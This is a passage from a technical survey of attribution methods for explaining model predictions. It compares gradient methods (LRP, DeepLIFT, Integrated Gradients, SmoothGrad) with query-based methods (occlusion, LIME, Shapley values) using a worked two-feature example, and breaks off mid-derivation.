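If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, zj is close to zero and the shares become very large. The small number ε, which takes the same sign as zj, prevents this. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust Explainability* that a larger ε also absorbs weak or contradictory contributions, which leaves a sparser heatmap.

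In the ceiling example, the output is 1 − h and h is 0, so the constant receives all the relevance of 1 and the features again receive (0, 0). This agrees with Ancona and colleagues, who proved that LRP with this rule equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, as long as ε is negligible.

LRP has other rules, including one that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Sarpong and Commey report that using different rules in different layers gives more faithful heatmaps than any single rule. The result about gradient times input does not apply to such combinations.

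### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues addressed saturation by comparing two runs of the network, one on the input and one on a reference input. DeepLIFT replaces the rate at each nonlinear step with a ratio, which they call a multiplier:

m = (change in the step's output) / (change in the step's input)

Both changes are differences between the two runs. This ratio can be nonzero even where the function is flat. For the ceiling function at (1, 0.5), with (0, 0) as the reference, the calculation is:

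1. Run the network on the reference. The ReLU's input is 1, h is 1 and f is 0.
2. Run it on the actual input. The ReLU's input is −0.5, h is 0 and f is 1.
3. Divide the changes at the ReLU. Its output changed by −1 and its input by −1.5, so the multiplier is 2/3.
4. Multiply along the way back. The weight from h to f is −1 and the weight on each feature is −1, so the multiplier for each feature is −1 × 2/3 × −1 = 2/3.
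5. Multiply by how far each feature is from the reference. This gives 1 × 2/3 = 0.67 for x1 and 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33 for x2.

The scores add up to 1, the full increase in the output. DeepLIFT also removes the jump in the threshold example. With a reference of 0, the score at x = 10.01 is 0.01.

This version of DeepLIFT, the "Rescale" rule, has a weakness that its inventors describe. If a network computes the smaller of two numbers, the rule gives the entire score to the smaller one, even though the output depends on both. DeepLIFT's inventors proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Integrated Gradients also gives the entire score to the smaller number. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with an even split and say that preferring either is "somewhat subjective."

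### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients keeps the ordinary gradient but computes it at many points. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from the reference r to the input x and average the gradient along it. They then multiply the average by each feature's distance from the reference:

ai = (xi − ri) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (r + α(x − r)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Here α is the fraction of the way from the reference (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). The integral is the average of the gradient over the points in between.

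For the ceiling function, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), so the point at α is (α, 0.5α). The two features add up to 1.5α, which reaches the ceiling of 1 when α = 2/3. Before that point, the gradient is (1, 1), and after it the gradient is (0, 0). The integrals are therefore:

a1 = 1 · (∫ 1 dα from 0 to 2/3 + ∫ 0 dα from 2/3 to 1) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

a2 = 0.5 · (∫ 1 dα from 0 to 2/3 + ∫ 0 dα from 2/3 to 1) = 1/3 ≈ 0.33

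The average includes the part of the line where the features still affected the output, so the flat part no longer hides their effect. The scores are always complete, because the small changes along the line add up to the total change in the output.

In practice, software takes the gradient at a limited number of evenly spaced points. With 10 points in this example, six lie below the ceiling and the scores are (0.6, 0.3), which add up to 0.9 instead of 1. With 100 points, they are (0.66, 0.33). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check for completeness by adding up the scores, and if the total is off, they need more points. Taking so many gradients makes Integrated Gradients much slower than the plain gradient, but the number of points doesn't depend on the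 number of features.

The straight line is only one possible path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5). Another path raises x1 to its full value first and then raises x2, which gives scores of (1, 0) because x1 reaches the ceiling alone. Raising x2 first gives (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs are complete. To defend the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two features should get equal scores if the function treats them identically and their values are equal in both the input and the reference. They prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line guarantees this symmetry.

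Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims. They offer four new sets of requirements. For each set, Integrated Gradients is the only method in a certain class that meets all the requirements. One set includes completeness and the requirement that a feature the function ignores should score zero. These results give good reasons to prefer Integrated Gradients to closely related methods, but they can't show that its requirements are the right ones, and they don't determine which reference to use.

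### True gradients and modified ones

Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP and DeepLIFT can use the same backward pass as the gradient, with a different rate at each nonlinear step. Zhang and colleagues adapted the Ancona group's table of formulas for a survey. The version below adds the scores for the ceiling function at (1, 0.5). In the table, σ is a nonlinear step such as a ReLU, σ′ is its ordinary rate of change, and z is its input.

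| Method | Rate at each nonlinear step | Multiplied by | Scores at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | σ′(z) | nothing | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | σ′(z) | xi | (0, 0) |
| LRP (ε rule) | σ(z) / z | xi | (0, 0) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (σ(z) − σ(zref)) / (z − zref) | xi − ri | (0.67, 0.33) |
| Integrated Gradients | σ′(z), with the whole gradient averaged along the line | xi − ri | (0.67, 0.33) |

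The plain gradient method, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients use true gradients. Grad-CAM does too, but takes them with respect to an internal layer. LRP and DeepLIFT replace the derivative with a ratio, while deconvolution and guided backpropagation filter the signal by its sign.

The LRP row shows why LRP matches gradient times input in ReLU networks. For a ReLU, σ(z)/z and the derivative are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. They differ for a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that outputs 0.5 when its input is 0. At z = 0.01, the derivative of a sigmoid is about 0.25, but σ(z)/z is about 50. In their tests, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with this rule failed to give meaningful scores for networks with sigmoids.

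DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give the same scores for the ceiling function because it has only one nonlinear step, but they can differ in larger networks. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the entire network, whereas DeepLIFT averages the gradient of each step separately and multiplies the averages, and a product of averages generally differs from the average of a product. Ancona and colleagues still found that the two methods usually gave very similar scores, so DeepLIFT is a good, faster approximation of Integrated Gradients.

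The approximation fails when a network multiplies two signals, as some networks for text do. Ancona and colleagues give the example of max(0, x1 − 1) multiplied by max(0, x2). At (2, 1) the output is 1, and at the reference (0, 0) it is 0. The DeepLIFT formula in the table gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2. Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to the correct total of 1.

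Integrated Gradients uses a network's internals only to make the calculation faster and more precise. A gradient is a property of the function the network computes, so anyone who measured it accurately by querying the network would get the same numbers. LRP and DeepLIFT include the values at individual units in their formulas, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect.

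### Noise

Gradient heatmaps of photographs often look speckled, with high scores scattered over irrelevant pixels. Ancona and colleagues tested a large image network and found that the scores from all the gradient-based methods they compared varied more between neighbouring pixels than the scores from covering up parts of the image. The signs of the scores were also unreliable on this network.

SmoothGrad is the most common remedy. It adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages the results:

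ai = (1/n) · the sum of ∂f/∂xi at x + noise, over n noisy copies of x

The noise in each copy comes from a normal distribution, and the user chooses its spread. Variations that appear in only a few copies largely cancel out. Sarpong and Commey explain that the average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the function, in which each output is an average over nearby inputs. This isn't true of versions that average the sizes of the gradients and ignore their signs.

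SmoothGrad also changes the scores in the ceiling example. If the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 24% of the noisy copies of (1, 0.5) fall below the ceiling. The gradient is (1, 1) for those copies and (0, 0) for the rest, so the average is about (0.24, 0.24). The scores are no longer zero, but they still measure sensitivity, so they are equal for the two features and don't add up to the output. SmoothGrad also needs one backward pass per copy and loses the advantage of using only the original input. In this respect it resembles a model-agnostic method, and it is equivalent to a variant of one called LIME.

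### Choosing the reference input

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients solve the problem of saturation by introducing a reference, and the scores then depend on it. For the ceiling function at (1, 0.5), Integrated Gradients gives:

| Reference | Output at the reference | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.67, 0.33) | 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

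All three rows are correct because each explains a different comparison. The last row explains why the output is no higher at (1, 0.5) than at (1, 0). Shrikumar and colleagues consider the need for a reference an advantage, since the plain gradient describes the function's behaviour at only one point. They also point out that gradient times input implicitly uses a reference of zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone isn't enough, because an image of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed change might score zero for "elephant", and attributions computed against that image would partly reflect the change. For text, they replace each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros. This isn't a valid input, but they argue that it works because training tends to shrink the representations of unimportant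 words.

If the reference is a black image, any pixel that is black in the photograph scores zero because the formula multiplies by xi − ri. This happens even if the network recognises the object by its black parts. The line from a black image to a photograph also passes through dim pictures that may be unlike the training data, where the network's gradients are less reliable.

Researchers have proposed several alternatives. One is the average training image, but for a large and varied collection of photographs this is a uniform grey. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Expected Gradients uses many references from the training data and averages the scores. If the only references are (0, 0) and (0, 0.5), and they are equally likely, the ceiling function's scores are the averages of the first two rows above, or about (0.58,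 0.17). These scores add up to 0.75, the output minus the average output at the references.

Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary image, but the user still has to decide which examples to include. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to report the reference along with the scores.

### Methods in current use

Integrated Gradients remains the best-established method for averaging gradients along a path. Sarpong and Commey call it the most widely used in their 2026 survey, which mainly covers work up to the end of 2024. Its variants include Expected Gradients, Blur Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients. Guided Integrated Gradients replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the gradients along the way, which is meant to avoid long flat stretches where most gradients are near zero. It keeps completeness but loses the symmetry that justified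 the straight line. Researchers are still proposing variants, such as Spectral Integrated Gradients in 2026.

The Grad-CAM family has grown in a similar way, and some newer members, such as Score-CAM, use no gradients. Score-CAM turns each feature map into a mask, applies the mask to the image and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight. It still needs access to the network's activations, so it doesn't fully belong to either family. LRP also remains in use. Sarpong and Commey count a version of it among the standard methods for transformers, the type of network behind language models.

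### Models without gradients or without access

A backward pass requires a function with a usable gradient. A ReLU has no derivative exactly at zero, but this rarely matters in practice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the scores Integrated Gradients gives for ReLU networks agree with those it gives for smooth approximations of the same networks. A decision tree is a much harder case because its output is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The same is true of any classifier that returns only a label.

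Baehrens and colleagues proposed in 2009 to remedy this by training a smooth imitation of the classifier and using the imitation's gradient. They tested the method on 150 iris flowers, with a classifier that separated Iris versicolor from two other species by comparing each flower with the four most similar examples. To imitate the classifier, they estimated the probability of each label at a given point from the labels of surrounding examples, with closer examples counting for more. The imitation matched the classifier with an error of 3%.

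The gradients showed that Iris setosa has smaller petals than Iris versicolor, while Iris virginica has larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would have shown only that petal size matters.

This remedy also works without white-box access, because the explainer can query the classifier to label as many examples as needed, as TREPAN did for its decision trees. But it also has a weakness of query-based methods, because the gradient belongs to the imitation and explains the original model only where the two behave alike. Baehrens and colleagues warn that fitting a good imitation requires care when there are many features. This applies to an image network with thousands of pixels, so someone who can only query one loses most of the advantages of the backward pass.

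## Model-agnostic methods and the case for treating the model as a black box

Model-agnostic attribution works for models without a useful gradient, such as random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees), and for models whose weights the explainer can't see. The explainer changes the input, runs the model again and calculates attribution scores from how the output changes.

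### The case for using only the outputs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that people should choose a model for its accuracy and explain it separately. They mainly oppose restricting people to models simple enough to read, such as short decision trees. They point out that a short list of rules can't handle a task like judging the sentiment of a sentence, because the vocabulary is too large. Several of their reasons also count against methods that depend on a network's internals.

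One reason to treat the model as a black box is that organisations replace their models. If a bank replaces a neural network with a random forest, a model-agnostic method still works and presents its results in the same way. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, made this point about users in fields such as medicine and marketing, who would otherwise have to learn a new kind of explanation with each new model.

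Using the same method for every model also lets us compare models of different kinds. Ribeiro and colleagues explained two classifiers' predictions for the sentence "This is not bad." One was a logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight. The other was a network that used embeddings, the lists of numbers that many language systems use to represent text. Both explanations were bar charts of the same four words, even though a reader can't interpret the individual numbers in an embedding. A gradient-related method would first score each of those numbers, and the user would then have to combine the scores into one for each word.

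The example also shows a limit of attribution: a list of scores cannot show how words act in combination. For the network, "not" and "bad" both had positive scores, because the two words make the sentence positive only when they appear together.

The explainer can also adjust the length of the explanation without changing the model. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which people found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050.

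The best evidence that such explanations are useful comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, the best-known method in this family. The paper examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, did worse on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). After seeing explanations for a few messages, people without expertise in machine learning were good at picking the version that did better on the web pages, while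 the test scores would have led them to the other one.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may have come from considering the predictions a second time. A gradient heatmap might also have highlighted the snow. These experiments show that attribution can expose a bad model, but they don't show that black-box methods do this better than gradient methods.

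Ribeiro and colleagues also admit several difficulties. Explanations of different predictions can seem inconsistent, because a flexible model may use the same feature in different ways. Some legal or ethical settings may require an exact explanation, which an approximation can't provide. Acting on the results is also harder than with a readable model, which a user can sometimes correct directly.

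### Occlusion

The simplest method replaces one feature at a time and measures how far the output falls:

ai = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei et al., 2025) traces this method to Zeiler and Fergus, who also introduced the deconvolutional network. For photographs, the explainer usually covers a whole patch, because covering a single pixel rarely changes the prediction.

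Take the ceiling function again (x1 + x2, capped at 1), with the input (1, 0.5) and 0 as the replacement value:

- Replacing x1 gives f(0, 0.5) = 0.5, so its score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- Replacing x2 gives f(1, 0) = 1, so its score is 1 − 1 = 0.

Occlusion detects the effect of x1, which the gradient missed, but it gives x2 a score of 0 because x1 alone is enough to bring the output to its ceiling. The scores (0.5, 0) add up to only half of the increase in the output.

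Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the expression "1 OR 1" to explain the problem. The expression is true if at least one of its parts is true, so hiding either part leaves the result unchanged, and a method that hides one part at a time gives both a score of 0. Occlusion can also count an effect twice. If a model returns the smaller of two numbers and both are 1, replacing either with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each number gets a score of 1, although changing both from 0 to 1 raises the output by only 1.

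### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It removes many features at once, in random combinations, and fits a simple surrogate to the results. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the input into units that people can understand. For text these are words, and for images they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A list of ones and zeros, called a mask, records which units are present.
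2. Generate random masks. For each one, build the altered input by deleting the missing words or greying out the missing patches, and run the model on it.
3. Give each altered input a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original. The number σ is the kernel width, which determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear function of the mask to the model's outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted inputs count most. The coefficients are the scores.

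To keep the explanation short, LIME usually allows only a small number K of nonzero coefficients. It first selects K units with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of those units.

The kernel width can change the scores considerably. For the ceiling function there are only four masks, with outputs of 0, 1, 0.5 and 1. Suppose LIME uses each mask once, fits a linear function with a constant, and sets D² to the number of features removed. The fit then gives these scores:

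| Kernel width σ | Weight with one feature removed | Weight with both removed | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | (0.51, 0.01) |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | (0.63, 0.13) |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | (0.72, 0.22) |
| Very large | 1 | 1 | (0.75, 0.25) |

A narrow kernel nearly reproduces occlusion, because the input with both features removed gets almost no weight. A wide kernel credits x2 for its effect when x1 is absent. The function doesn't determine which width is right. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that LIME's usual kernel divides nonlinear effects among the features quite differently from the kernel that produces Shapley values, described below.

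LIME's random sampling can also make scores differ between two runs on the same prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of its weights, but later work gives reasons to doubt this. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, and Deng and colleagues list three variants (OptiLIME, S-LIME and BayLIME) developed to make the scores more stable. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, add that, as far as they know, LIME software doesn't test the fitted function on held-out altered inputs. The function may therefore fit a small sample well but match the model's behaviour badly.

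LIME's inventors tested its faithfulness on logistic regressions and decision trees that they had trained to use at most 10 features for any prediction, so they knew which features an explanation should include. LIME found more than 90% of those features on average. A method that removed features one at a time did much worse on the trees, where changing one feature often has no effect on the prediction. They also tested the method of Baehrens and colleagues, which takes the gradient of a smooth approximation of the classifier. It found few of the features, probably because it has to approximate the whole classifier, whereas LIME only has to approximate it near one input.

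Even close to the input being explained, a linear function may fit the model poorly. The units can also be wrong for the task. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches can't reveal that this model responds to the colour of the whole picture.

### Shapley values

Occlusion removes a feature while all the others are present, but a feature's effect can depend on which others are present. Shapley values average the effect over every possible combination of the other features. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In attribution, the features are the members and the prediction is what they earn together.

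Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S (a "coalition") keep their values and the explainer replaces the rest. With n features, the score of feature i is:

ai = the sum, over all sets S without i, of |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark denotes a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the coalition S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S join before i when the features join in random order. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average effect on the output over all orders.

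For the ceiling function at (1, 0.5), with 0 as the replacement value, the coalition outputs are 0 for no features, 1 for x1 alone, 0.5 for x2 alone, and 1 for both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Effect of x1 | Effect of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 joins first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x2 joins first | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The scores (0.75, 0.25) add up to 1, the full increase in the output. Integrated Gradients gave (0.67, 0.33), which is also complete. Shapley values correct both of occlusion's errors. When a model returns the smaller of two numbers and the numbers are equal, each receives half the credit. For "1 OR 1", Štrumbelj and Kononenko point out that somebody who knows neither part would expect the result to be true with probability 3/4. Knowing both parts raises this to 1, and each part receives half the increase, or 1/8.

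The main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. For any given v, they are the only scores that have four properties:

- The scores add up to the total change in output.
- Two features with the same effect on every coalition receive equal scores.
- A feature that never changes the output of any coalition receives zero.
- If one game is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

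In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) propose a different set of properties. The most important is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature's effect on every coalition increases or stays the same. They prove that, among methods that give each feature a score for being present, only Shapley values combine consistency with completeness. They call the resulting scores SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations".

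Both theorems take v as given. They determine how to divide the effects among the features, but not how to replace missing features, which the explainer has to decide first.

### Estimating Shapley values

An exact calculation requires the output for every coalition. Each feature is either in or out, so n features have 2^n coalitions. That is 4 for the ceiling function, about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30.

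Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid most of this work by sampling. To estimate the score of one feature, their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random input y.
2. Build two inputs. In both, the features that come before feature i in the order take their values from x, and those that come after it take theirs from y. Feature i itself comes from x in one input and from y in the other.
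3. Run the model on both and record the difference in output.

The estimate is the average of these differences. Suppose the algorithm is estimating the score of x1 for the ceiling function, and it draws y = (0.2, 0.3) and puts x2 first. It then records f(1, 0.5) − f(0.2, 0.5) = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Because y varies, this version compares the prediction with an average over many inputs instead of a single reference such as (0, 0).

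The number of samples needed for one feature depends on how much the differences vary, not on the number of features. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that even in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature are enough to bring 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values. In their tests, about 1,000 samples per feature gave a reasonably small error. The total still grows with the number of features. On a 279-feature data set about irregular heartbeats, explaining one prediction of their slowest model took more than an hour on a laptop of the time.

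KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses LIME's procedure with different weights. It fits a linear function to the outputs of the coalitions and gives each coalition S the weight:

weight(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. With four features, a coalition of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and a coalition of two has a weight of 1/8. LIME gives the most weight to inputs with little removed, but KernelSHAP gives equally high weight to inputs with almost everything removed, which show what a feature does nearly alone.

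The formula gives an infinite weight to the empty coalition and to the full one, which forces the linear function to match both outputs exactly. For the ceiling function, the constant must therefore be 0 and the scores must add up to 1. The other two coalitions have equal weight, so the fit minimises:

(1 − a1)² + (0.5 − a2)²

Since a2 = 1 − a1, the minimum is at a1 = 0.75 and a2 = 0.25, which are the Shapley values. The very wide LIME kernel also gave these values, but equal weights generally don't produce Shapley values when there are more than two features.

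When there are too many coalitions to run them all, KernelSHAP runs only a sample of them. Each query helps to estimate every feature's score, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm samples separately for each feature. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* compares regression with averaging over random orders on two decision trees, one that uses 10 features and one that uses 3 out of 100. Regression was much more accurate for the same number of queries.

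### Learned feature selectors

The methods above start again with every prediction, whereas a learned feature selector does most of its computation in advance. Zhang and colleagues describe training a second model, the selector, to choose a fixed number of features for any input. Training maximises the mutual information between the chosen features and the output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Calculating this exactly is usually intractable, so training uses an approximation.

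Once trained, the selector explains a new prediction in a single run, which is useful for explaining millions of predictions. However, it only chooses features and does not assign them contributions that add up to the output. The explanation also depends on a second trained model, which can make mistakes of its own.

### How many queries each method needs

The table compares how much computation each method needs to explain one prediction with n features. The comparison is for an explainer that always uses the same replacement value, except in the sampling method, which draws new values each time.

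| Method | Runs of the model | With 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 run and 1 backward pass | 1 run and 1 backward pass |
| Occlusion | n + 1 | 21 |
| LIME | chosen by the user | 5,000 in its inventors' timing tests |
| Shapley values, sampled 1,000 times per feature | 2,000 × n | 40,000 |
| Shapley values, exact | 2^n | 1,048,576 |

Sampling reduces the number of queries by about 96% in this example, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of features. But with 10 features there are only 1,024 coalitions, so evaluating all of them takes fewer queries than taking 1,000 samples per feature.

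The time each query takes matters as much as the number of queries. With 5,000 samples, LIME explained a prediction from a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a prediction from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

The usual way to save queries on images is to group pixels into larger units. Occlusion takes 10,001 runs for a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, but only 101 if the explainer divides the image into 100 square patches. The explanation then can't distinguish between pixels in the same patch. An explainer can also save time by using the model's structure, as TreeSHAP does for decision trees, but it is then no longer model-agnostic.

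### What to put in place of a removed feature

The main difficulty with model-agnostic methods is that the scores depend on what replaces a removed feature. Three replacements are common, and a made-up example shows how much the choice affects the scores.

A shop predicts its daily ice cream sales in dollars as 10 times the temperature shown by sensor A. Sensor B hangs next to it and always shows the same temperature. Both readings are inputs, but the model ignores B. The average temperature is 20 degrees and today it is 30, so the model predicts 300 dollars, compared with an average of 200. The Shapley values are:

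| Replacement | Where the new value comes from | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | one chosen value, here 0 degrees | 300 | 0 |
| Marginal | the data, regardless of the features that remain | 100 | 0 |
| Conditional | only those cases in the data that match the features that remain | 50 | 50 |

Fixed replacement compares today with a day at 0 degrees, and marginal replacement compares it with an average day. With conditional replacement, someone who knows only that B shows 30 can infer that A does too, and so expects sales of 300 dollars. Either reading alone therefore raises the expected prediction from 200 to 300 dollars, and the two sensors share the increase. Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional replacement agree only if the features are independent.

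Fixed and marginal replacement can create inputs that never occur. When marginal replacement removes A and keeps B, it may combine a reading of 15 from A with a reading of 30 from B, although the sensors always agree. The training data contain no such day, so training did not determine what the model should predict for it. A second model that computes 5·A + 5·B would make the same predictions on every real day. But with marginal replacement, its scores are 50 and 50, while the first model's are 100 and 0. With conditional replacement, the two models have the same scores.

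Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection about altered photographs. A dishonest developer can also exploit such unrealistic inputs to hide how a model behaves on real ones.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares how existing methods remove features. Occlusion sets them to zero, LIME uses default values for images, and KernelSHAP uses marginal replacement. Others blur part of the image. Some methods avoid replacement by training a model that accepts missing features, or by training a separate model for each set of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko earlier used separate models but gave them up, because retraining requires the original training data and makes the method depend on the learning algorithm. With retraining, the scores also partly describe models other than the one in use.

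### True to the model or true to the data

The disagreement is mainly between supporters of marginal and conditional replacement. The first group objects that conditional replacement can credit a feature the model doesn't use, like sensor B, while the second objects that marginal replacement relies on impossible inputs. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favors conditional replacement, arguing that fixed and marginal replacement put too much emphasis on the model's algebra and too little on the statistical structure of the data.

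*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. Marginal scores are "true to the model" because they describe how the model uses its inputs, while conditional scores are "true to the data" because they also reflect how the features are related in the world. The paper's experiments used linear models, for which both kinds of score are easier to calculate.

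Chen and colleagues compared marginal and conditional scores for loan applicants who want to know what to change to be accepted. They trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each type of score, and set as many as ten features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is nearly true by definition, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. But it still shows the practical problem with conditional scores, which can lead an applicant to change a feature that doesn't affect the decision.

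The other main experiment concerned a biologist who uses a model only to learn which genes affect how a cancer responds to drugs. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also credited genes that the model had left out. The marginal ranking also improved when they trained a different model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Some of the disagreement between the two kinds of score therefore disappears if the model itself reflects the correlations.

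Sometimes the goal is to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues used health records of 25,535 people to train a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a conditional score because it is correlated with some of the inputs. An auditor could use the same approach to check whether a lending model indirectly relies on a protected characteristic that its developers removed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler analysis of correlations can also reveal such indirect reliance.

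*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option for cases where one feature influences another. If exercise lowers blood pressure, causal scores include the part of exercise's effect that works through blood pressure, which marginal scores leave out. When two features only share a common cause, as the sensors share the weather, the causal scores equal the marginal ones. But this method requires knowing what causes what, which can't be learned from the model or its outputs.

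Conditional scores are also hard to calculate, because an explainer that uses only exact matches in the data may find very few. For example, if today's temperature, humidity and wind speed are each unique in the shop's records, any one of them identifies the day, so all three receive equal scores regardless of how the model uses them. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that conditional scores are highly sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive. The usual remedy is to estimate the missing values with another model. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this with large models built for tables of data.

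The name SHAP covers both kinds of score. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement, but KernelSHAP simplifies the calculation by treating the features as independent, which makes the replacement marginal. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over when to use each kind as ongoing. Both kinds require a sample of realistic inputs in addition to queries. A bank can draw this sample from its own records, but an outside auditor with only black-box access may have to choose a fixed replacement or build a sample from other sources.

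## The view that both families compute the same thing

Some researchers argue that gradients and queries are two ways of obtaining the same explanation. The main evidence is a theorem by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021). *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* compares SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, with C-LIME, a variant of LIME that needs only queries. If both methods use the same noise, their expected scores are identical. Other papers have since fitted larger groups of methods into a single formula, but methods that share a formula can still give different scores.

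### SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME

C-LIME, short for "continuous LIME", adds normally distributed noise to the feature values, runs the model on the noisy copies, and fits a linear function to the outputs by ordinary regression. The function's coefficients are the scores. Unlike LIME, C-LIME doesn't delete features or limit the number of nonzero coefficients, and it gives every copy the same weight because the noise already produces more copies near the input than far from it.

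Let z be a noisy copy of the input x. The covariance matrix Σ describes the noise, including how strongly the noise on one feature goes together with the noise on another. The theorem is:

expected SmoothGrad scores = expected C-LIME scores = Σ⁻¹ · cov(z, f(z))

Here cov(z, f(z)) lists the covariance of each feature with the output. A covariance is positive if the output tends to be high when the feature is high. If the noise is independent for each feature and has variance σ², the formula becomes:

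score of feature i = cov(zi, f(z)) / σ²

The proof derives this expression twice. One feature is enough to show how it works, with E denoting an average over the noise. C-LIME looks for the numbers w and b that minimise E[(f(z) − w·z − b)²]:

1. The best b makes the average error zero, so b = E[f(z)] − w·x.
2. With this b, the quantity to minimise is var(f(z)) − 2w·cov(z, f(z)) + w²·σ².
3. Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = cov(z, f(z)) / σ².

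For SmoothGrad, Agarwal and colleagues use Stein's lemma, a result from statistics. The density p(z) of the normal distribution has the slope p′(z) = −(z − x)/σ² · p(z). Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p:

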